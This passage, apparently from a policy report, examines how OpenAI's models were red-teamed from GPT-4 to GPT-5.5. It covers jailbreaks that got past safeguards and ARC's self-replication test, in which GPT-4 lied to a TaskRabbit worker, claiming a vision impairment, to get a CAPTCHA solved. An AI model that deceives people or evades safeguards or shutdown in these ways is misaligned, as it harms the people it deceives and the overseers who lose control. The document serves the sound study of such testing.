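Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. He had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it also found a place to make the compound.

In the system card, OpenAI described a similar but lower-risk exercise. A red-teamer gave GPT-4 tools for searching the literature, looking up molecules and checking a commercial catalog, then asked it for purchasable alternatives to a leukemia drug. The red-teamer tried to buy one of the compounds GPT-4 proposed. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the red-teamer's home.

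The card also states that red-teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, which is hard to reconcile with White's account. The statement may have referred to GPT-4 without added tools, or OpenAI may have distinguished between suggesting a compound and engineering one. The public cannot tell, because it has only OpenAI's summary and not the experts' reports. An auditor with access to both could have quickly found the explanation.

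The red-teamers' other findings suggest that GPT-4 was more useful for saving would-be attackers time than for replacing expertise they lacked. When red-teamers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, GPT-4 in some cases saved several hours of research without loss of accuracy. But its answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones contained more errors. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code and write convincing phishing emails when given background on the target, but was poor at building working attacks.

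The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives an example of how OpenAI used a red-team finding. An expert wrote a prompt framed as a description of a new way to make a dangerous chemical at home, leaving the model to fill in the procedure. An early version of GPT-4 supplied the steps. OpenAI then collected more training data to teach the model to refuse such requests, and the version it launched on March 14, 2023 refused. OpenAI also used red-teamers' prompts in its safety training, in which a second copy of GPT-4 graded the model's replies against written rules. The training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The experts' work also helped OpenAI decide which automated evaluations to build.

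OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. That improvement reflects all of the company's safety work, and nobody can say how much the red team contributed. Comparing the launch version with GPT-4-early would have been a better test of the fixes than comparing it with an older model.

Several testers saw the model improve. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who examined its use in cyberattacks on military systems, was surprised at first by how detailed its instructions were. She and other security testers found that its responses became considerably safer as the months went on. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University thought OpenAI had done a "pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. But Pakzad still found overt stereotypes about marginalized groups in later versions.

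Murgia wrote that the findings allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results would not appear in the public version, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. The company acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, still worked on the launch version. In one of its own examples, that version agrees to write a program that calculates attractiveness from race and gender, with a note that the subject is controversial. An engineer called Shane Jones later pointed out publicly that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in plain English, and OpenAI thanked him for this in the card.

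### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether the model could replicate autonomously, which means copying itself to new servers and acquiring the money and other resources to keep the copies running, all without human help. OpenAI called this risk speculative, but it would be very serious in a more capable model, because people might be unable to shut down a system that kept copying itself.

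A language model only produces text, so ARC had to give GPT-4 a way to act. ARC's researchers wrote a simple program that let the model run computer code, reason step by step in writing and hand tasks to new copies of itself. They told the model it was running on a cloud server and had the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. Then they asked it for plans and judged whether these could work.

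Next, ARC's researchers tested GPT-4 on the individual steps, such as renting a server with money from a digital wallet, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces of its own activity and running a phishing attack on a specific person. A researcher supervised each action and fed the results back to the model. When GPT-4 failed, the researchers sometimes corrected a mistake to see how much further it would get. They faked the results of illegal or dangerous steps, and the phishing targets were people who had agreed to take part or ARC employees playing a role.

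In an episode that became famous, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

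The story shows that GPT-4 could invent a lie to further its task and tell it to a stranger. It is much weaker evidence of autonomy than it sounds, because an ARC researcher was copying the model's messages into the chat and could have stopped at any time. Some people thought it reckless to run such a test with real servers and an unsuspecting worker. ARC's supervision answers this criticism fairly well, particularly as OpenAI was about to release the model to the public with far less supervision.

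ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. The test had two large gaps. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), so a failure might have come from poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability. It also never had access to the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at some kinds of problem-solving. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions.

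The system card is inconsistent about what ARC's test showed. Near the beginning, OpenAI concluded that "the current model" was probably not yet capable of autonomous replication. In the detailed account, it wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launch model. The second statement is better, because the test found only that some early versions failed under light elicitation, and that humans had to help with many of the steps. GPT-4 seems to have been well short of autonomous replication, but the test could not rule out that someone with more access and time would have got further.

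ARC agreed that its testing so far was "insufficient for many reasons" and hoped that such evaluations would become more rigorous as models became more capable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up ...?* (2023).

### Complaints about the exercise

Some critics objected to the word "red-teaming", which suggests a determined team imitating a real enemy. Much of what the GPT-4 experts did was looser, such as asking difficult questions in their own field and noting where the model went wrong. OpenAI had partly conceded the point in a footnote, describing much of the work as stress testing and boundary testing. It said it was adopting clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances", but kept "red team" for the time being because it had used that term with its collaborators.

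OpenAI was slow to adopt the clearer terms. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* defined red-teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. This dropped the attacker's mindset from the 2020 definition, broadening the term to fit what OpenAI's testers did. OpenAI didn't start listing experts' assessments of capabilities separately until 2025. Still, anyone who read the card could see what the testing involved. OpenAI called the exercise very useful for gaining insight into a new model, but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

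The complaint that testers could not see whether the fixes worked is about half right. OpenAI gave Kahn and others successive versions of the model, so they saw it improve. But the versions with safeguards that OpenAI lists for its experts were precursors of the one it launched. OpenAI describes its adversarial testing of the launch version, on March 10, 2023, four days before release, as internal. Outsiders could therefore say that the fixes seemed to be working, but not that they had worked in the finished product.

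Other testers doubted that red-teaming would be enough even if companies did it well. Aviv Ovadya, who studies AI's effects on democracy, said the experience had taught him that "red teaming alone is not enough". He proposed "violet teaming", in which a company works out how its model might damage an institution or public good, then helps people use the same model to build defenses. For example, if a model makes fraud easier, people trying to detect fraud should get early access to the model. Ovadya argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that as much of this as possible should happen before release.

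Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, said that things behave differently once people are using them, so testing has to continue after release. She also wanted a public ledger of incidents involving language models. The 2020 report had similarly recommended that developers share incidents. OpenAI told Murgia that it took safety seriously, had tested plug-ins (which connect ChatGPT to other companies' services) before launching them, and would update GPT-4 regularly as more people used it.

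The most personal criticism came from Labenz. He published it in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had removed Sam Altman as chief executive. According to Nathan Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, his time as a tester had led to an encounter with the board. He came away with the impression that it did not know about GPT-4's jailbreaks and had not tried the model before its early release. (His answer to the question in his title was "I don't think so".)

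If Labenz is right, this is a more serious problem than a shortage of hours. The US Navy's submarine red team could go straight to a senior official, but OpenAI's testers reported to the staff who were building the product. Their findings may not have reached the people with the authority to stop the product. However, this is one participant's account, and Labenz later softened it, telling the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that the situation at OpenAI had always been better than it looked to him as a red-teamer.

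More broadly, OpenAI argued that red-teaming was only one of its precautions. It spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, and combined training with usage policies, monitoring and filters. It also acknowledged that many risks remained and said it expected to learn from releasing the model. This is a reasonable position on testing, but it lets the company alone decide how much risk to accept. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that there was no outside standard for judging whether OpenAI had done enough, since NIST's framework for managing AI risks deliberately sets no acceptable level of risk.

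### GPT-4 against the seven requests

| Request | What happened with GPT-4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive red-teaming | More than 50 outside experts, plus OpenAI's own staff | Met |
| Shared practices and tools | A short account of the method and free software for evaluations | Partly met |
| Community across companies | None, though ARC also worked with Anthropic | Not met |
| Wider range of experts | Many fields, but mostly Western and highly educated people | Partly met |
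| Auditors with privileged access | ARC tested early versions and could not fine-tune them | Not met |
| Funding and accountability that keep auditors truthful | OpenAI chose the testers and paid many of them, with no outside oversight | Not met |
| Public results | A summary with selected examples | Partly met |

The first verdict is debatable, because a working year or less of expert time is not obviously "extensive" for a model with so many uses. But the 2018 report never defined the word, and OpenAI's employees also did a good deal of testing. The company also brought in outsiders months before release, which neither report had asked for.

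In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI said it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies" and referred readers to the system card for its first steps. The card describes red-teaming and the ARC test. ARC came closest to being an auditor, since it was an outside organization using its own methods on a specific question, but it did not have the final model and said it had not done enough to settle the question. The technical report also withholds GPT-4's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. The 2020 report had proposed dealing with this kind of secrecy by letting an auditor see what the public could not. OpenAI said it planned to show further technical details to more outsiders, but their role would be to advise on how much to publish.

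OpenAI still deserves some credit on accountability. It thanked 41 outside testers by name and stated that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans or policies, which made it harder for the company to use their reputations for its own benefit. Naming the testers also made them easier for journalists to find, and 14 spoke to the Financial Times within about a month of the launch, some quite critically. Their views are the main independent check on OpenAI's account of the exercise.

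OpenAI published much less from its red-teaming than Anthropic had the year before. It described its examples as "cherry picked" to illustrate particular risks, so readers cannot learn from them how often the model failed. There were good reasons to withhold White's nerve agent, but they don't apply to the instructions OpenAI gave its testers, or to most of what Pakzad and Gollo found about bias.

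## The OpenAI Red Teaming Network and the idea of a shared community (2023 to 2026)

OpenAI recruited its GPT-4 testers for that model alone. In September 2023 it invited experts to join the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a standing list of people it could call on for any model or product. OpenAI described the Network as "a community of trusted and experienced experts". The 2020 report had also suggested a community of red-teamers, but one that would work across many companies rather than for OpenAI alone.

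### Joining the Network

In its call for members, OpenAI listed 26 fields, including chemistry, cybersecurity, anthropology, child safety and steganography (hiding messages inside other content). It looked for people with expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but did not require technical skill or experience with AI. It also wanted members from a range of countries and people who spoke more than one language. OpenAI had admitted that its choice of GPT-4 testers was narrow, and these criteria address that.

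OpenAI chose the members, then chose among them again for each project. It told applicants that they should not expect to test every new model and that even five hours a year would be useful. It paid members for their time on projects. Members worked under nondisclosure agreements, and some of the work could stay confidential indefinitely, though they could still publish their own research. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that members would remain anonymous, which OpenAI's call for applicants does not mention. If they did, journalists would have found it harder to reach them than the GPT-4 testers, many of whom OpenAI had named.

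Between projects, members could talk to each other about "general red teaming practices and findings". This part of the Network most resembles the 2020 idea of a shared community.

OpenAI called the Network a complement to outside governance practices such as third-party audits. That description is fair, because members tested models but had no role in checking the company's claims about them. It would therefore be unreasonable for critics to fault the Network for not being an audit, or for OpenAI to count it as one.

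### One company's list and the 2020 proposal

| | Community suggested in 2020 | OpenAI's Network |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Professional red-teamers from different organizations | Experts in 26 fields, chosen by OpenAI |
| Focus | One well-defined kind of AI, at many companies | Many kinds of risk, at one company |
| Output | Published practices, case studies, workshops and policy advocacy | Findings for OpenAI, which publishes some of them |
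| Advice to other companies | Regular recommendations, even to companies outside the group | Not part of the plan |
| Cost | Shared among developers | Paid by OpenAI |
| Company secrets | An unsolved problem | Nondisclosure agreements |

The Network falls furthest short in sharing knowledge between companies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* pointed to a precedent in computer security, MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalog where anyone defending a computer system can look up tactics that attackers have used against others. Network members' contracts left OpenAI to decide whether to warn other companies about a new attack. The Network also did nothing for small companies that could not afford a good red team.

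In other ways the Network went further than the proposal. The 2020 report's section on red-teaming concentrates on safety and security because its contributors specialized in those fields, whereas OpenAI also recruited experts in law, education, healthcare and finance. OpenAI avoided the problem of trade secrets by leaving out its competitors. A company is much more likely to show an unreleased model to people under contract than to a group that also advises its rivals. A community set up as the 2020 report suggested might have published excellent guides without ever getting access to a model before launch.

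### Testing GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepts speech and images as input and can respond in speech. More than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries tested it between early March and late June that year, separately from METR and Apollo Research. The Network was probably the main source of these red-teamers. OpenAI did not say that they were members, but its account of the testing listed their areas of expertise under the same 26 headings, in the same order, as its call for Network members.

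The testing had four phases. First, 10 people tried an early checkpoint that handled only sound and text, and they could send it just one message per conversation. Thirty people then tested a version that could also take in images and had some early safeguards. In the third phase, 65 people tested a version that could produce images too, with better safeguards. In the last, 65 people talked in real time to near-final versions through the iPhone app. These numbers add up to 170, so some people must have taken part more than once. (In a safety update, OpenAI gave the number of outside experts as more than 70, perhaps because it counted them before the work was finished.)

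In the last phase, outsiders tested release candidates in the app that customers would use. This was an improvement on the testing of GPT-4, when outsiders had tried the safeguards only on versions that preceded the one launched.

OpenAI also published better evidence that its fixes worked. It compared the released GPT-4o with an early version of the same model, whereas it had compared GPT-4 with an older model. In tests where the model should have refused to identify a speaker by voice, the early version refused 83% of the time and the released version 98%. On questions about a speaker's personal traits, such as intelligence or accent, the share of acceptable responses rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI measured these results itself, and they don't separate the red-teamers' contribution from the rest of its safety work.

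### OpenAI's guide to external red-teaming

In November 2024 OpenAI described its methods in a paper by Ahmad and colleagues. The paper is the company's fullest response to the request that developers share their red-teaming practices.

The paper recommends choosing testers by first asking what could go wrong, who might be harmed and who or what might cause the harm. The answers differ between models. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more interested in people who knew about misinformation and bias.

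Ahmad and colleagues find drawbacks in every kind of access, even to the released product, which has all its safeguards but is already in public use. This is a good argument for testing in several rounds, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The paper is less convincing when it leaves deeper access, including for "thorough capability elicitation", to other kinds of assessment. However OpenAI classifies the exercise, outsiders need thorough elicitation to find out the worst a model can do.

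The paper also explains how to turn a red-teamer's discovery into a repeatable test. People testing DALL-E 3 found ways to make it produce misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI took some of their prompts and had GPT-4 write many similar ones. The language model that passes users' requests to DALL-E 3 was supposed to refuse these prompts or rewrite them harmlessly, and OpenAI used GPT-4 again to check whether it had. The company could then run the same test cheaply on later versions.

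This is a sensible way to get more out of expensive experts, and it partly answers the complaint that red-teaming captures only a single moment. But variations on a known attack won't reveal new kinds of attack, so the company still needs to bring in people with fresh ideas.

Ahmad and colleagues describe other limits. Red-teaming costs a lot, and spending hours on violent or hateful material can harm the people who do it. Testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, testers need more expertise to tell whether an answer is dangerous.

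The paper concludes that companies should combine red-teaming with "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers. OpenAI's own staff therefore agreed with one of the main criticisms of the GPT-4 exercise, that the company alone had decided how much risk was acceptable.

### What became of the Network

Applications closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI said it might reopen them "in the near future", but it still listed them as closed in November 2026.

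OpenAI went on using the Network. In December 2024, *Early access for safety testing* listed it as part of the company's external red-teaming and invited other safety researchers to apply to try OpenAI's next models. The new program gave researchers more freedom than a typical red-team project, since they could design their own evaluations or demonstrate dangers that OpenAI had not thought of. OpenAI stopped taking applications about three weeks later, on January 10, 2025.

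The most detailed account of Network members' work is about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT released in July 2025 that can operate websites. OpenAI asked 16 members with doctorates relevant to biosafety to get past its safeguards against biological weapons. Each picked a scoring guide based on one way of making such a weapon, then tried to get the highest score. They sent in 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI said that before launch it had either patched each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It didn't say how many fell into each group, which makes the safeguards harder to judge.

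Other members, who had no background in biosafety, piloted an experiment on whether ChatGPT agent would help a beginner make biological weapons. Contractors without biology training then answered questions on the subject, once with ChatGPT agent and once with only search engines and similar resources. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on the toxin abrin and barely changed on anthrax. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect, but it had designed the experiment to detect only large effects, so a modest one remains possible.

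These projects were narrower than the open-ended exploration of GPT-4, and their results are easier to interpret. They also used only a small part of the Network's range of expertise, since its anthropologists and economists had little to contribute to a contest about biological weapons.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's outside testing grew much larger. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported more than 400 external testers and experts and over 5,000 hours of work. That is at least two and a half times the likely number of hours for GPT-4, though it averages about 12 hours per tester. OpenAI did not say how many of the testers belonged to the Network. Some were outside organizations, and others were specialists recruited for a single purpose. For example, 25 people with backgrounds in defense, intelligence, law enforcement and security tested whether GPT-5 could help plan violent attacks.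 They compared its answers with those of an older model, o3, without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's safer 65% of the time.

When OpenAI described its work with outside assessors in November 2025, it mentioned "structured red teaming efforts" but not the Network. Outside campaigns continued in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes red-teaming aimed at advanced cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. That July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced an AI model that attacks other models. OpenAI said human red-teaming takes too long to keep up with new models, and reported that GPT-Red succeeded in far more test scenarios than human attackers. OpenAI plans to use GPT-Red alongside human red-teamers.

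By 2026 the Network seems to have become one of several sources of testers. It served OpenAI as a recruitment list and did not grow into a community for the whole industry.

### Testing across companies

A public event in August 2023 came closer to red teaming shared across companies. At DEF CON, a large security conference in the United States, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and four other developers. Researchers from Data & Society, a research institute, observed the event and described it in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues. Participants had 50 minutes to try any of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to claim to be a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as successful, including more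 than 1,000 for the credit card challenge.

Nobody had to be on a company's list to take part, and the event tested competing companies' models with the same challenges. But the organizers had fixed the challenges in advance, so participants could not uncover "unknown unknowns", and finding those was the 2020 report's main reason for wanting red teams. Some participants thought this meant the event did not count as red-teaming. The 50-minute slots also left little time to develop a difficult attack.

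Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, a month earlier. The Forum collected accounts of its members' red-teaming, and Feffer and colleagues drew on them for four of their six case studies, one from each founding company. This partly meets the 2020 recommendation to share practices. But the Forum's members are companies, whereas the 2020 report described a possible community of individual professionals who could criticize companies and advise those outside the group.

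In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its Claude models to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, which avoided mistakes but made them less useful.

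Each company had a commercial reason to make the other look bad, though publishing both sets of results made an unfair test easier to spot. The bigger limitation was that the models were already public, so the findings could not affect the decision to release them. The exercise still let people who had spent years testing one company's models apply what they knew to another's, which the Network could not do. It involved only two companies, both of which already had large safety teams. The smaller developers that the 2020 report was meant to help could read the published results but did not have their own models tested.

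### Disagreement about what counts

Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. That recommendation goes well beyond what either governance report asked for. People agreed much less about what an external red team should do. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and found the term "red-teaming" applied to many different activities, with different assumptions about what an attacker could do.

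In all six of the case studies by Feffer and colleagues, red-teaming found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none of the six led to a decision not to release the model. The companies didn't necessarily ignore their testers, since they may have fixed the worst problems. But Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep a company's own team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and that outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to block it.

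"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" proposes questions for organizers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including which version is tested, what kind of attacker they have in mind, how much time and money is available, what counts as success, and who will fix the problems found. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o campaign covers the versions, dates, team and interfaces well, but omits the hours worked, the pay and how often attacks succeeded. Its later account of ChatGPT agent reports results much more fully, giving the number of submissions and how many exceeded its thresholds. OpenAI's reporting has improved, but the company still decides for each model what to report.

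Friedler and colleagues think red-teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw. A leaked credit card number is an obvious failure, but people can disagree about whether an answer is fair. They also object to using red-teaming as a seal of approval, because it covers only the attacks that somebody tried. They want outside groups to have full access to the system, the findings to be disclosed, and people and money to be already in place to fix what testers find.

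However, Ahmad and colleagues point out that full disclosure could help people misuse a model by showing them new ways around its safeguards. A company could still publish its hours, costs and failure rates without revealing any successful prompts. It could also name the significant risks that its testers knowingly left unexamined, as Feffer and colleagues recommend. This information would help a hospital or school judge whether the testing was relevant to it much more than a few selected examples would.

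### Researchers without an invitation

All of OpenAI's programs depend on the company's permission. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had noted that people with no connection to a developer had too little incentive, and no formal process, to find and report safety and bias problems. The bounties it recommended would also give these outsiders a legal way to report flaws.

Researchers who test a model on their own initiative may have to behave like the users a company is trying to stop. When OpenAI tested its defenses for ChatGPT agent, it ran two days of its red-teamers' conversations through its misuse detection system. Staff then reviewed and banned the account of every red-teamer who had been active. The result was encouraging for the defenses, and the red-teamers presumably didn't suffer for it because they were working for OpenAI. An independent researcher who asked the same questions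 could permanently lose their account. OpenAI also warned that it might report users to the police in extreme cases.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to give researchers two protections. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules for disclosing their findings. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that companies' own access programs are a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses the participants and may favor researchers it expects to be friendly.

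A company could object that a criminal would claim to be a researcher. This is a serious objection to protecting researchers' accounts, because a company that sees somebody asking about nerve agents can't wait months to learn whether a paper results. It is a weaker objection to the legal promise, since that would cover only people who had followed the rules, and a court could enforce it once the facts were known. Companies could also let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers beforehand.

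OpenAI has since given outsiders another route, a bounty launched with ChatGPT agent. It rewards "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat the product's biological safeguards across a series of questions. OpenAI described the program as public, but researchers need an invitation or a successful application to take part. The program covers only biological risk and, like the Network, protects people whom OpenAI has approved.

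## Testing by the UK and US government institutes (2023 to 2026)

OpenAI chose who could join each of its testing programs. From late 2023, the British and American governments set up institutes with their own staff, budgets and methods. AI companies neither hire nor pay these testers, which removes two common reasons to doubt outside testing, but the companies can still refuse to provide a model.

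### What the Bletchley summit agreed

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what they agreed, is cautiously worded. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that developers and others should assess new models rigorously before and after deployment. Governments recognized that they had an increasing role in ensuring that outsiders do some of this assessment. No company promised to give a government any particular model, or to wait for the results before releasing one.

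The statement also gives governments a role in the external evaluation of models "developed within their countries", with help from other governments "as appropriate". On that wording, Britain had a clear role in testing models from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but a much weaker claim to access American ones. Another clause preserves each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens from models deployed in its territory, which gives it a reason to want early access but does not grant a right to it.

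British ministers described the outcome in stronger terms. In a press release, the UK government said it moved away from leaving responsibility for determining safety "solely with the companies". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. Many people understandably took this as a promise of early access, although the written statement contains no such promise. The next year's dispute was largely about whether companies had kept it.

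At the summit, the UK also launched UK AISI, whose first task was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

### The 2024 dispute over early access

In spring 2024 Politico reported that most leading companies had not given UK AISI early access to their models. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the reporting, only Google DeepMind had shared models before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had signed the 2018 report, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

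Clark had a point about the difficulty of testing before launch. A company usually finishes a model only shortly before release, and a government team needs secure access, working software and enough time to learn how the model behaves. But Google DeepMind had managed to arrange such testing, so the difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

UK AISI's own account was more positive than Politico's but did not contradict it. In May 2024 AISI wrote that it had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies and had tested a frontier model before deployment. Testing one model is consistent with one company having cooperated. The other companies had not broken the promise as worded in the Bletchley statement, but they had fallen short of the version Sunak gave the public.

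The institute could test public models without an invitation. That April, it tested models that were already available on hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards, and found that even basic jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards. The finding was useful, but because the models were already public, people with bad intentions could have discovered the same weakness just as early.

Access improved over the year. In November 2024, officials said companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading" (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). The officials also wanted the legislation the government had promised, which would underpin the institute's powers. They had no legal way to compel a company to take part.

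### The American agreements and the joint tests

The US institute was part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute. Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024) reports that the institute would get early access to major new models, and Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* adds that access would continue after release.

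These agreements went further than Bletchley because each named one company, one institute and a specific kind of access. They were still voluntary, and a memorandum of understanding normally records the parties' intentions without legally binding them.

The two institutes soon used their access to jointly test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, in both cases before release. AISI published the results on November 19 and December 18, 2024, when both models were already on sale, but the institutes had given Anthropic their findings on Claude in advance.

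The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards. They ran separate but complementary tests, using written questions, tasks in which the model acted as an agent with software tools, and open-ended probing by experts. For comparison, they gave the same tests to earlier models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

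The US institute tested models' hacking ability on 40 public security challenges. Claude solved 32.5% of them and o1-preview solved 35%. The full o1 solved 45%, including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. The US institute also scored models on a set of machine-learning tasks, from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best human result. Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. The institutes also got past Claude's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks.

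Except for the work on safeguards, these tests were more like evaluations than red-teaming. Comparing a new model with earlier ones shows how much capability it adds, which is what a government worried about hacking or weapons most needs to know, but it can't show what level of capability is too dangerous. The institutes set no threshold that either model had to stay under, and neither report recommended for or against release.

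The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned that their time and resources had been limited. More of either might have changed the conclusions. As with ARC's test of GPT-4, a low score might have reflected poor elicitation.

### New names and narrower missions

In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and AISI said its new name reflected "a clearer, more focused remit". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats both changes as part of a wider shift in which governments recast AI questions as national security matters and fewer people get to discuss them.

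The British institute's work stayed largely the same after it was renamed. It has since published studies of how chatbots persuade people, whether they flatter their users, and whether they would sabotage safety research. In November 2025 it described tests for misaligned behavior on several Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. It also tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. By the end of 2025, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

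CAISI's mission changed more. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agency had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI plan. CAISI was now the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Its purposes included "voluntary product improvements" and understanding how the United States compares with other countries.

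This gave CAISI agreements with five companies, but not with Meta, which took part at Bletchley. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and companies often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. It could also test models in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies. This access was deeper than most of OpenAI's red-teamers had, and it comes close to the "privileged and secured access" that the 2020 report called for auditors to have. But under the 2020 report's proposal, the public would also learn an auditor's conclusions, and it has not learned them for most of these evaluations.

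The terms of access are mostly private too. OpenAI lists its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately from its third-party assessments. The contract excerpts it has published are for outside assessors that it treats as suppliers, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI has the same right to approve what a government institute publishes.

### GPT-5.5 and the untested fix

In April 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. It found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done this before, and Anthropic had withheld that model from the public. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.5 to everyone, rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests, and give vetted security professionals fuller access.

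The institute also tested those safeguards, and its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. UK AISI could not test the final version well enough to check this claim.

Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring and account bans added further protection. But Hashim objected that testers could not verify this, and that the company would have had no obligation to listen to them even if they had.

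The first half of the complaint is hard to answer. Outsiders who tested GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023 could not check the safeguards on the finished model, and three years later a well-funded government institute had the same problem with a far more capable model. OpenAI's reassurance also covers only jailbreaks that somebody had already found and verified, and UK AISI had needed just six hours to find a new one. OpenAI could have given the institute another six hours with the final version. If the institute had found no jailbreak, that would not have proved the safeguards sound, but it would have been better evidence than the company's own assurance.

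Hashim also thinks no developer should decide whether a model like this is safe enough to release. Brundage, as the 2026 launch of AVERI showed, wants outside audits but doubts that governments should approve models before deployment. Letting UK AISI test the final safeguards and publish its findings would partly satisfy both of them without giving the institute a veto.

Pre-release tests can also miss a model's abilities. After UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the institute a newer checkpoint. AISI found that this checkpoint was better at hacking, and it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks.

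### The model Britain did not get

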